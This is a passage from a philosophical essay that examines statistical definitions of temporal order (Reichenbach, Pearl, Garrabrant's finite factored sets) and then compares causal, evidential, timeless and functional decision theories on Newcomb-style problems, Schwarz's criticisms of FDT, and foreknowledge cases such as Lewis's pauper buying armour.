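Coincidences in the numbers can also mislead. Suppose we replace R with E, a common effect of M1 and M2 that happens with probability 81/82 when both are 1, 1/2 when they differ, and 1/82 when both are 0. Whatever M1 is, M2 is 1 with probability 0.9 if E happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. So E screens off M1 from M2 exactly as L does, and the probabilities no longer distinguish the two ends of the graph. Reichenbach thought this case was usual, but it depends on very precise figures. If we changed 81/82 to 80/82, the screening off would no longer be exact.

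Such coincidences are rare in nature if nothing tends to produce them, but some devices are designed to produce them. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all weathers by turning up the heating when it's cold outside. The weather and the heating both affect the room's temperature, yet records may show no correlation between that temperature and either of them.

Exact dependence between variables also causes problems. When R is exactly M1 + M2, anyone who knows R and M1 can work out M2 by subtraction. Knowing L then adds no information about M2, even though M2 is a copy of L. A program that removed the link between two variables whenever other variables screened them off would therefore remove the link from L to M2. This is why R needed occasional errors in the example for statistical time.

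A commenter on "Timeless Causality" described a case where Yudkowsky's rule gives the wrong answer. On Monday a man buys two windows of the same mass, the biggest he can afford with the money in two bank accounts. On Tuesday vandals break both, and some of the glass falls inside the house and the rest outside. L1 and L2 are the bank balances, M1 and M2 are the masses of the windows, and R1 and R2 are the masses of glass inside and outside.

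Suppose the balances come to $400 and the glass costs either $4 or $8 a kilogram. Each window then weighs either 50 or 25 kilograms. If we know only the balances, learning the mass of one window tells us the mass of the other, so the balances don't screen off one mass from the other. If we know instead that 60 kilograms of glass fell inside and 40 outside, each window must have weighed 50 kilograms, and we would learn nothing new about one by weighing the other. By Yudkowsky's rule, the broken glass caused the windows and the windows caused the bank balances.

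Another commenter called this cheating because the two masses are always equal. The critic answered that the example works just as well if the man wants one window to be twice as heavy as the other. A better objection to the example is that it breaks the rule's assumption that the past produces the two middle values separately, because the price of glass affects both windows and is missing from the list of variables. If we add the price to the left-hand side, the balances and the price together determine the mass of both windows, and so does the broken glass. Both sides now screen off, so the rule gives no verdict. That is better than the wrong verdict, but we had to already know something about how people come to own windows to see that the price was missing.

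More broadly, Pearl suggests that statistical time agrees with the clock as "a byproduct of the human choice of linguistic primitives", and not because of any feature of physical reality. Someone who described the world with very different variables might find that statistical time ran backwards. Pearl and Verma speculated in 1991 that evolution led us to prefer variables that make the future easy to predict, since predicting what comes next is more urgent for survival than explaining what has happened. If they are right, the agreement between statistical time and the clock is poor evidence that causes always precede their effects, because we chose the variables that produce it.

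### Garrabrant's finite factored sets

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to infer an order without being told which variables to use. He points out that Pearl's method starts with a probability distribution and a given list of variables, and that much of the inference depends on that list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason correctly from the wrong variables. Including every variable that anybody could define, to avoid choosing among them, works badly with Pearl's method because many of them are exact functions of one another.

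Garrabrant begins with a finite set of possible outcomes. A variable is a question about the outcome, and it divides the set into parts, one for each answer. He calls a group of questions a factorization, and the questions in it factors, if every combination of answers fits exactly one outcome. For the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, the questions "Is it less than 2?" and "Is it even?" form a factorization, because each of the four combinations of answers fits a single number.

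He then makes three definitions:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose answers are enough to work out its value.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y contains at least one more.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, illustrates these ideas with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the questions of whether each cell was alive at the start. The history of a cell's state after one step contains nine factors, one each for the cell and its neighbours. The history of its state after two steps contains 25, including those nine. So the cell's state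 after one step is strictly before its state after two, which matches their order in time. Garrabrant compares histories with past light cones in relativity, which contain everything that could have influenced an event. If one event can influence a later one, the past light cone of the first lies inside that of the second.

To find such an order in data, we need a link between histories and probabilities, which Garrabrant's main theorem provides. If the factors are statistically independent, as separate coin tosses are, then two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every assignment of probabilities to the factors. He proves the same for orthogonality given a third variable, which is his version of screening off. So if we observe that two variables are independent and assume that this isn't a coincidence, we can infer that their histories don't overlap. *Factored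 space models* (2024) develops the framework further and proves a similar theorem.

### An order from two bits

Consider two bits with these probabilities:

| First bit, second bit | Probability | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1% | No |
| 0, 1 | 9% | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 81% | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 9% | No |

Let X be the first bit and Y the second. They are correlated, because Y is 1 in 90% of the cases where X is 0 but in only 10% of the cases where X is 1. Pearl's method can't determine the direction of causation here, because X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both.

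Garrabrant also considers V, the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The bits differ 90% of the time when X is 0 (9 out of 10) and 90% of the time when X is 1 (81 out of 90). So V is independent of X. It isn't independent of Y, since the bits differ in about 99% of the cases where Y is 0 and in only half of those where Y is 1. The argument that X is before Y then runs as follows:

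1. X and V are independent, so (if this is no coincidence) their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X. Every factor in the history of X must therefore be in the history of Y or the history of V.
3. None of them is in the history of V, so all of them are in the history of Y. This makes X before Y.
4. By the same reasoning with X and V exchanged, everything in the history of V is in the history of Y too.
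5. V can take either value, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X, so X is strictly before Y.

In the simplest model that fits, X and V are separate random bits, each equal to 1 with probability 90%, and Y depends on whether they are equal. Garrabrant thinks the method can therefore distinguish basic properties from derived ones. His example is an object that is blue or green and also carries a 0 or a 1. One could invent a colour word that depends on both the colour and the number, just as Y depends on X and V. If colour and number are independent, the method places "blue" before the invented word.

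The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the independence is no coincidence. A machine could generate Y first, making it 1 with probability 18%, and then set X to 1 with probability 81/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1. The four percentages would be the same as before, so Garrabrant's method would still put X first, even though the machine produced Y first. The only reason to reject this hypothesis is that it is more complicated than supposing X and V are separate bits, since it requires such unusual probabilities.

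The commenter cousin_it pointed out that the crucial independence appears automatically when X and Y each have probability 1/2. Suppose X is whether a person is taller than the median, and Y is whether she is older than the median. X is independent of the exclusive-or of X and Y, so the argument would place height strictly before age, which makes no sense. Y is independent of it as well, so the argument would also place age strictly before height, which is a contradiction. M1 and M2 in the earlier example have the same problem. Garrabrant replied that his method is meant for probabilities without such special symmetries, and that people should avoid using it with probabilities of exactly 1/2.

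The converse of the rule fails too. Cousin_it's example is whether a person has a car on Monday and whether she has one on Tuesday. If people without cars are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, then whether she has a car on Monday is correlated with whether that changes by Tuesday. The independence that the rule requires is missing, even though Monday comes before Tuesday. Garrabrant agreed that his rule applies in one direction only, so the order can't be inferred from a lack of independence.

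### Whether this order deserves the name "time"

Cousin_it also questioned what "before" means here, using some envelopes with numbers inside. Consider three stories:

- Alice looks into three envelopes. Bob looks into ten, including Alice's three.
- Alice looks into three envelopes and tells Bob what she found. He then looks into seven more.
- Bob looks into ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them.

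If the factors are the numbers in the envelopes, the history of Alice's knowledge contains three factors, and the history of Bob's contains those three and seven others. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in every story, even the last one, in which she got it from him. Cousin_it concluded that "before" means more like "depends on fewer basic facts".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that it isn't quite right to call the relation causal, but he defended it in part. The contents of three envelopes do seem to come causally before the contents of all ten together. If Alice's beliefs match the envelopes in every possible world, nobody can change her beliefs without changing the envelopes. We think of Bob's report as the cause because we imagine interfering with what Alice hears, and so imagine that she could be wrong. Once the model allows for that, her beliefs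 depend on an extra factor that Bob's don't, and they no longer come causally before his.

This defence seems right about what the model contains, but it makes the order a poor guide to action. Someone who wants to change what Bob knows won't succeed by changing what he tells Alice, yet CDT could recommend trying this if it treated "before" in this sense as "is a cause of". To guide action, the order would have to be combined with a list of possible interventions, which Garrabrant's definitions don't supply.

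In another of cousin_it's stories, Alice looks into three ordinary envelopes and a special one, and tells Bob only what the ordinary ones contain. Bob looks into seven more. In Garrabrant's order, Alice's knowledge isn't before Bob's, because it depends on the special envelope. If she later forgets what was in that envelope, her remaining knowledge is before his, so forgetting seems to have moved her into the past. Garrabrant accepted that his order disagrees with physical time here. He explained that her knowledge after forgetting is a new variable with less information, and that he considers a variable to be nothing more than the information it contains.

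He gave several reasons for using the word "time" anyway. The order gives sensible results in the Game of Life. It can also be defined naturally in terms of relevance. X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. But when cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant said he didn't have "a great answer, which isn't a great sign". He suggested that people who learn about the situation are more likely to end up knowing X without Y than Y without X.

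The two also discussed worlds in which the past and future determine each other. Cousin_it objected that in such a world the final state is as good a source of factors as the initial state, and would give a different order. Garrabrant agreed that a large computation has an enormous number of factorizations, each with its own meaning of "before", but said the initial state can still stand out because the parts of the world may be independent at the start and correlated later. In his example of a world with two cells, the first cell stays the same at each step and the second becomes the exclusive-or of the two.

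If the cells start as independent bits that are each 1 with probability 90%, then after one step they have the probabilities in the table above. They are no longer independent, which distinguishes the starting state. But one more step returns the second cell to its initial state, and the cells are independent again. In Garrabrant's order, the second cell's state after two steps is strictly before its state after one step. He accepts that some later events will be independent in this way, and says that they merely represent the state at time 0.

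His order therefore tracks where information comes from, and it matches the order of time only when later states mix information that started out separate. Yudkowsky's rule and Pearl's graphs also rely on independent random influences entering a process at only one end. Reichenbach hoped to derive the direction of time from probabilities alone, but none of these methods explains why the independent influences in our world enter at the earlier end. To explain that, supporters of these methods may have to appeal to the low-entropy beginning of the universe, as Albert and Loewer do.

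## Decision theories in which a computation determines earlier events

At first, screening off seems to support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor examines the agent at 7:00 and fills the opaque box, or leaves it empty, at 7:30. She chooses at 8:00. Let S be the complete physical state of her brain and surroundings at 7:00, F the forecast and A her act. If the predictor's errors have nothing to do with whatever happens to her after 7:00, then

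P(F | A & S) = P(F | S)

So S screens off the act (A) from the forecast (F). Since S came before both, this gives the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, with arrows from S to F and from S to A but none between F and A. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives essentially this graph as the causal theorist's analysis, which supports taking both boxes.

The equation holds for someone who knows S and can work out everything that follows from it. Yudkowsky argues that it can fail for someone who knows S but hasn't worked out what the agent will do. To fix this, he adds a node to the graph that doesn't stand for an event at a particular time.

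### Two calculators

He introduces the argument with an example about dice. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune in sealed envelopes. Each recipient rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The number on the slips is an ordinary common cause of the two sums, so it screens off one sum from the other.

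Two calculators now replace the dice, each set to multiply 678 by 987. They are so far apart, and show their answers so nearly at the same time, that no signal could pass between them first. An observer has inspected both machines, transistor by transistor, and knows which calculation each will perform. He hasn't done the multiplication, but someone has told him that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and he thinks these equally likely.

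| Displays | If the inspected states screened off one display from the other | What the observer should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 669,186 on both | 25% | 50% |
| 669,168 on both | 25% | 50% |
| A different number on each | 50% | 0% |

The last column ignores the small chance of a fault. He would be foolish to pay even ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186 and the one at Neptune shows 669,168.

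The same factory may have made both machines, but the observer has already examined everything the factory put into them, so neither their shared origin nor a hidden physical cause can explain the correlation that remains. He still doesn't know the product of 678 and 987. Yudkowsky therefore adds a logical node for this product, with an arrow to each display. A logical node stands for the output of a computation, which has no date. Once the observer learns the product from something else the node has an arrow to, such as a pocket calculator, he can't learn anything more about one display from the other.

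Someone who saw all the consequences of her beliefs at once would not need this node, because she would already know that the product is 669,186. Yudkowsky claims that our uncertainty about computations "exhibits causelike behavior", because it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as our uncertainty about physical causes. He denies claiming that numbers physically move transistors.

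This is a convincing account of what the observer should expect to see. However, causal graphs also represent what would happen under an intervention, and nobody can intervene on the product of 678 and 987. The calculator example shows that an accurate graph of someone's uncertainty needs the extra node, but it takes a further argument to show that an agent should treat such a node as something she sets when she chooses.

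### One undated node

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so other people can copy it exactly.

1. Andy arrives at 7:00, and the experimenters copy him together with his simulated surroundings.
2. They run the copy. A recording tells it that the experimenters have already dealt with the opaque box, and asks it to choose.
3. They put $1,000,000 in the box only if the copy takes that box alone.
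4. At 8:00 Andy himself hears the same recording and chooses.

By 8:00 the box is already full or empty, and nothing that Andy's body does can affect it. But unless the hardware fails, Andy and his copy can no more choose differently than the two calculators can give different products. An observer who has inspected Andy's state at 7:00, without working out what he will do, still expects the two choices to match. So the graph needs a logical node, D, for the output of Andy's decision computation. Its arrows run

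- from Andy's state at 7:00 to the copy's choice and to his own choice at 8:00
- from D to the same two choices
- from the copy's choice to the contents of the box
- from the contents and Andy's own choice to the payout

The graph has no arrow from Andy's choice at 8:00 to the copy's earlier choice. Someone who insists that physical causes come before their effects can accept every arrow between physical events. D has no date, so its arrows run neither forwards nor backwards in time.

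Under timeless decision theory (TDT), Andy should choose as if he were fixing D, wherever that computation runs. If he sets D to "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put in the million, and Andy receives $1,000,000. If he sets D to "both boxes", the copy takes both, the opaque box stays empty, and Andy receives $1,000. He should therefore take one box. If he intervened on his own 8:00 choice instead, that choice would no longer depend on D, the contents would stay the same, and taking both boxes would again get him $1,000 more.

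The same method applies to the twins who think alike and choose in separate rooms. A single logical node represents their shared reasoning and has an arrow to each twin's choice, so an agent who follows TDT cooperates. This node connects the twins, which dropping the temporal restriction did not do by itself. An agent who follows TDT therefore rejects both the fixed-past rule and the no-signal rule, without supposing that anything travels into the past or faster than light.

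Yudkowsky appeals to consistency to argue that Andy should intervene on D and not on his physical act. Bob, a causal decision theorist, might watch a thousand games and see that the predictor is always right. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob expects it to contain the million. When his own turn comes, he reasons that the box would be empty even if he took only that box. He has replaced the graph that worked for everyone else with one that makes him a special case. In a game like Andy's, he would also be imagining a world in which one computation has two different outputs.

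A causal theorist can answer that an intervention is supposed to treat its target as a special case. Yudkowsky offers a test on Bob's behalf. If some outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressed the button that gives Bob only the opaque box, he would find it empty, as he expected. This resembles using Price's random device against a predictor who cannot foresee its result. But Bob makes no decision when something else presses the button, so the dispute is over whether the test shows what his own choice would achieve.

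Yudkowsky admits that no experiment can settle this, because the theories disagree only about acts that the agent does not perform. But he thinks it counts in TDT's favour that someone who follows it can try the other act once, out of curiosity, and get the result she predicted. If Bob decided to take one box just once, he would have to predict a different outcome from the one he predicted when he rejected that act.

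### Predictors who do not run a copy

Most versions of Newcomb's problem don't include a perfect copy of the agent. A predictor may still reach the same answer as the agent by a shorter route, as the young Gauss is supposed to have done when he found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If a shortcut provably gives the same output as the agent's own reasoning, Yudkowsky lets a single node represent both.

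For a predictor who sometimes errs, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. The expected values then match EDT's, so taking one box has a much higher expected value than taking both when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

Yudkowsky calls his reasoning here "somewhat ad-hoc". He defends the direction of the arrow by saying that changing how the agent decides would change the forecast, but changing the predictor's model would not change her decision. This seems right about a predictor who studies her reasoning, but it doesn't apply to one who relies on something merely correlated with her choice, such as a gene. She therefore can't tell from the 99% record alone which graph to use.

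She may not need to know for certain that the forecast depends on her computation because, as with backward causation, a credence of just over one in a thousand is enough to favour taking one box.

### Genes and termites

Logical nodes would be of little use if they also made the gene in the chewing-gum case depend on whether a person chews. Yudkowsky begins by asking how the gene could stay correlated with chewing once people had read the research. If they all followed CDT, they would all chew, and the correlation would disappear. He therefore imagines that people without the gene follow a simple form of EDT and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers follow a different procedure and chew.

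His graph has a logical node for the output of each procedure. An arrow runs from the gene to a person's act, because the gene affects which procedure her brain runs. No arrow runs from the gene to either logical node, because genes can't alter the output of a fixed computation. No arrow runs from either node to the gene, because people's genes don't depend on any earlier calculation of what they would decide.

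Suppose a carrier considers setting the output of her procedure to "avoid gum". In the world she imagines, all the carriers avoid gum, the gene is as common as before, and a carrier's risk of death rises from 89% to 99%. Avoiding gum is no longer a sign of good genes, because the carriers now avoid it too, so she should chew.

The forecast came from modelling the agent's reasoning and the gene did not, which distinguishes the cases without reference to dates.

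Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, apply a similar distinction to two earlier events in a single story. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), is a successor of TDT in which an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. In the story, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether this is true and forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

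- the house has no termites, and she will pay
- the house has termites, and she will not pay

The letter arrives and explains all this. EDT recommends paying, because, given that she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is sound. CDT recommends refusing, because paying would not get rid of any termites. FDT also recommends refusing. Suppose the chance of termites is 10% and the predictor never errs. The expected losses are

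- output "pay": 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900
- output "refuse": 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Both the infestation and the decision to send the letter came before her choice. In FDT only the letter depends on her decision function, because the predictor consulted a model of that function before sending it, and no such model affected the infestation. So although FDT agrees with EDT about the two boxes, it doesn't make the past depend on every choice that is evidence about it.

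### "Change" and "determine"

Some writers count a decision theory as causal if it uses inherently causal language. Yudkowsky accepts that TDT is causal in this sense. He wants to keep causal language but drop the word "change" when discussing decisions and their outcomes. Two-boxers say that the agent's choice cannot change what is in the box. Yudkowsky agrees, but replies, as defenders of backward causation do, that the agent cannot change the future either.

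Yudkowsky suggests that when people feel they have changed the future, only their forecast of it has changed. For example, a lecturer expects never to get tenure, works harder, and a year later expects to get it. He proposes saying that a decision "determines" an outcome rather than "changes" it, and allows this wording even when the outcome is already fixed.

He tests the proposal on a version of Newcomb's problem that Martin Gardner published in 1974. In this version, the second box is transparent and contains a paper with a large whole number written on it. The agent can't test whether the number is prime, but she receives $1,000,000 if it is. The predictor chose a prime only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. Gardner thought it obvious that an act of will cannot turn a prime number into a composite one.

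Yudkowsky replies that if a person's decision is the output of a fixed computation, she can't change her decision either. He thinks it can still determine what the predictor did. Suppose she takes one box and the number is prime. To consider taking both, she can imagine that the predictor wrote down a composite number instead, which doesn't require any prime number to be composite. But she can see the number on the paper. If she holds it fixed, she has to imagine that this same number is composite, which is impossible if it is prime, though she doesn't know that it is.

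Replacing "change" with "determine" removes one argument for two-boxing, that the past is fixed in a way the future isn't, but it doesn't establish that the choice determines the forecast. A two-boxer can adopt the new word and still say that her decision determines how many boxes she takes but not what is in them. Yudkowsky can answer her only by claiming that her decision and the forecast come from the same computation, or from closely related ones.

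### Drescher's view, FDT and loops

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher had already defended an acausal means-end relation, in which an act can be a means to something it does not cause. On that view, taking one box can be a means to finding the million even though it does not cause the money to be there. TDT explains this connection by saying that the act and the forecast both depend on the same computation.

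Yudkowsky and Soares call this connection subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function. If a calculator on each side of the universe is adding 6,288 and 1,048, both depend on the sum, even if humans built one and aliens built the other with no shared history. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a clerk copies down what the Paris calculator shows, her writing depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had shown something else.

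The formulas for CDT and FDT differ in the node on which the agent intervenes:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a))
- FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value of V, which measures how good the outcome is for her, and "do" marks an intervention. ACT is her physical act. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function, given her probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. (For simplicity, the CDT formula leaves out her observations.)

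Yudkowsky and Soares say they use a separate logical object only to simplify their explanation, and take no position on whether such objects exist. If we instead say that the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast depend on each other, we get a loop, which causal graphs don't allow. In "Saving Time", Garrabrant, who developed finite factored sets, treats such loops as a problem to be solved. If he is right, an undated node may be a useful way to draw the graph, but we would still need an account of time in which the loop doesn't arise.

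### When the million is in plain view

Drescher also devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put in the million only if it forecast that she would take just one box if she saw that both were full. She sees that both are full. CDT and EDT now both recommend taking the two boxes, because she knows that doing so pays $1,000 more. FDT still recommends taking only the box with the million.

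This case threatens to produce another loop, because what she sees depends on the forecast, the forecast depends on how she would respond, and her response depends on what she sees. FDT avoids it by using one logical node for her output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that everyone who sees an empty box takes both. Among 100 people with each policy, we would then expect:

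| Policy on seeing the million | People who see it | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 99 | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes | 1 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Derek Parfit's story about a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue her only if she is going to pay him $1,000 when they reach the city. Once she is there, paying gains her nothing, but people who would refuse to pay rarely reach the city. Many people who would take both boxes think she should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure.

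The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls FDT's advice in such cases "insane". In one of his examples, a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar choice again. FDT tells him to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of his options. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

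The table does not settle the matter, because it compares policies. If we compare only people who are looking at the million, those who take both boxes do better by $1,000. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might prefer one that follows FDT, but says that this would depend on the agent's surroundings, since someone might reward agents who follow CDT and punish those who follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a problem unfair if it penalises people for how they decide, but not if it responds to a forecast of what they do. That distinction seems reasonable, but it shows only that the predictor's game is fair. It doesn't explain why someone who can see the million should leave $1,000 behind.

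The agency theory of causation does not support FDT when the box is transparent. According to Price, an agent must treat as fixed whatever she already knows, which would include the contents of a transparent box. So someone could accept his argument for taking only one box when that box is opaque, and still take both when it is transparent.

### Supposing a different output

To use FDT, an agent has to consider what would be true if her decision function had a different output. If the function outputs "one box", then "it outputs both boxes" is mathematically false, like "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337". Philosophers call conditionals with impossible suppositions counterpossibles, and they disagree about how to evaluate them.

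Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked this way, supposing that it recommends taking both boxes would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also sees a problem with the agent's probabilities, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

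Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be impossible for the conjecture to be false. Yudkowsky adds that an agent who is still deciding does not yet know which of the outputs she is considering is impossible, provided she admits some chance that further thought will change her mind. This deals with the round square problem while she is undecided, since she can't yet derive a contradiction.

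FDT doesn't specify how much else the agent should alter when she supposes that its output is different. Suppose FDT recommends taking one box when the small prize is $1,000. If it had recommended taking both, would it also have recommended taking both when the small prize was $900? Schwarz points out that without an answer, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph with the right arrows, and say that how to construct it is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

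Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of person who takes one box. This avoids an impossible supposition, since such people exist, and a predictor who had studied such a person would have put the million in the box. But if she imagines being a different kind of person, it is unclear whether her twin would still be like her. In the chewing-gum case, she might also have to imagine having different genes. So this proposal also needs a rule about what to hold fixed.

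Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that CDT, too, involves impossible suppositions. In one of their examples, Death always correctly predicts where people will be, and has already written down where he will meet a woman tomorrow. She is in Damascus, and can stay there or spend $1,000 on fleeing to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000,000 and knows that Death will be wherever she goes. According to FDT, she should stay and save the $1,000. If she follows CDT, she treats Death's appointment as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to be in, she has reason to choose the other.

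Now she is offered, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death cannot foresee. Letting it choose her city would give her a 50% chance of surviving. CDT calculates that one of the two cities already offers at least that chance, so the coin isn't worth a dollar. This is a serious objection to CDT as the paper presents it, because she believes throughout that she is certain to die without the coin. But a flaw in CDT's hypothetical scenarios doesn't give us a rule for constructing FDT's.

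Schwarz also finds it unclear what FDT claims. If someone has an ordinary empty box in front of her, the natural view is that she would get nothing if she took only that box. If FDT implies that she would get a million, it is a form of CDT with an unusual view of such conditionals, and it needs an argument for that view. If FDT concerns only what would happen if it gave a different recommendation, its supporters should stop claiming that she would get a million by taking the box. Schwarz recommends the second reading, which would keep FDT consistent. Its supporters would still have to explain why her choice should depend on what would happen if FDT recommended something different, rather than on what would happen if she took only that box.

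### Which processes run the same computation

A logical node has arrows to every physical process that runs the computation, so an agent needs to know which processes those are. This is easy for two calculators of the same design but harder for people, because no two people reason from exactly the same inputs.

Yudkowsky considers a predictor who simulates Andy a million times in rooms of every colour except green, and finds that 999 of every 1,000 simulated Andys take one box. The real Andy is in a green room. The colour of the walls seems irrelevant to his reasons, so we expect him to take one box too. The simulations would have no bearing on his choice if the slightest difference in input made his computation a different one. In another example, Mary works out whether Mary should chew gum and Norman works out whether Norman should. Yudkowsky writes that "in a sense they are the same computation",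 since we could replace both names with "I".

This is hard to turn into a definition. Counting two computations as the same whenever their outputs provably match would connect Andy's choice to far too much, because if his computation does output "one box", then the statement that it does so is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4 and to every other provable truth of arithmetic. The rule would have to cover only the equivalences that he can recognise before he knows his own decision, which depend on how clever he is and how long he has thought. Two agents in the same position might then draw different graphs without either making a mistake.

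The question has practical consequences in a case that Schwarz calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born. Suppose that his life is worth 100 to him without children and 70 with them, that never existing is worth 0, and that he is 50% confident about his father. He then compares

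- output "have children": 70
- output "don't": 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50

FDT tells him to have children. CDT tells him not to, since he already exists and his life is worth 30 more without them.

A defender of FDT can question whether the father's choice came from the same computation, given his different wife, income and century. But the twins and the predictor also differ from the agent, so she needs a principled reason why only the father's differences matter. She could instead accept the result and treat the man's existence like the million in the transparent box, which he already has but would probably have lacked if his decision function had a different output. Under FDT, he should then make himself miserable for the sake of a birth that he knows has already happened.

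## Foreknowledge and time travel

Most of the predictors discussed so far could have worked from evidence available before the choice, such as the agent's character or a copy of her mind. An oracle, such as a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream, gets information from the later event itself. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow counts knowledge as foreknowledge if it is at least partly about the future and the future events it concerns cause the agent to believe it. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't qualify, because the future snow doesn't cause the belief.

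Foreknowledge in this sense is a case of backward causation, so anyone who thinks that causes by definition can't have earlier effects must call it impossible. Gallow points out that a person could still reasonably take seriously the possibility of having it. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, adds that many real people trust psychics, and that people need advice even when they are mistaken.

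### The pauper's armour

In a 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, Lewis explained why foreknowledge troubled him more than Newcomb's problem (quoted in Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024, *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*). His example was someone who must fight in a battle and could spend everything she has on armour. She learns, through trustworthy news from the future, that she will survive, but not whether she bought the armour.

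Gallow adds numbers. Her chance of surviving is 90% with armour and 10% without. She values surviving with her savings at 11, surviving without them at 10, dying with them at 1 and dying without them at 0. If there were no oracle, the expected values would be

- buy: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- don't buy: 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2

and she should clearly buy.

Suppose she treats the report as settled because it came before her choice. If she will survive whatever she does, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11, so she should not buy the armour. This reasoning assumes both that the oracle's words are fixed and that they would be true whichever act she chose. The order of events supports only the first assumption. She could hold the words fixed and still suppose that they would turn out false if she didn't buy the armour.

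If she treats the report as an effect of the outcome, arrows run from the armour to her survival and from her survival to the report. The oracle may then have foreseen her survival because she was going to buy the armour. In that case, the report gives her no assurance that she would have lived without it. If she is not going to buy, the report shows that she will be lucky. Let c be her credence that she will buy. Using the chances to work out what the act she doesn't choose would have brought, Gallow gets

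- buy: c × 10 + (1 − c) × 9 = 9 + c
- don't buy: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 11 = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 20%, and keeping the money is better if c is below it.

| How she treats the report | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Her survival is settled whatever she does | 10 | 11 |
| The report is an effect, and she is sure she will buy | 10 | 2 |
| The report is an effect, and she is sure she won't buy | 9 | 11 |

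Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying was rational, since there were "excellent reasons both ways". He did not think that keeping the money appealed to people only as a way of managing the news. The pauper has already had the good news, and neither act would improve it. Lewis also wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down in such cases. EDT also recommends keeping the money, but a causal theorist might be drawn to keeping it without any sympathy for EDT.

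Philosophers disagree even about which choice Lewis's formula supports. Gallow puts the chances into the formula, and buying comes out ahead, 9 to 2, whatever the oracle reported. Stern discusses a case with the same structure and takes the formula to support skipping the precaution, because what will happen to the agent is already settled.

### Hitchcock's rule

Hitchcock (2016), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, applied causal graphs to choices that involve crystal balls and time travellers. As Gallow explains the proposal, it changes the order of two steps. Under orthodox CDT, an agent updates her credences on everything she knows and then works out what each act would bring about. Under Hitchcock's rule, she supposes that she has intervened to perform the act and only then updates on what she knows. If F is the event she foresees, the value of an act A is

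Σ P(w | F, do(A)) × V(w), summed over every way w that things might turn out

The order makes no difference when her evidence concerns only things her act doesn't affect. It matters for the pauper because armour affects survival. Hitchcock's rule gives 10 for buying and 11 for not buying, so she should keep her money. He therefore rejects the premise that an agent should take in all her evidence before considering what her acts would do.

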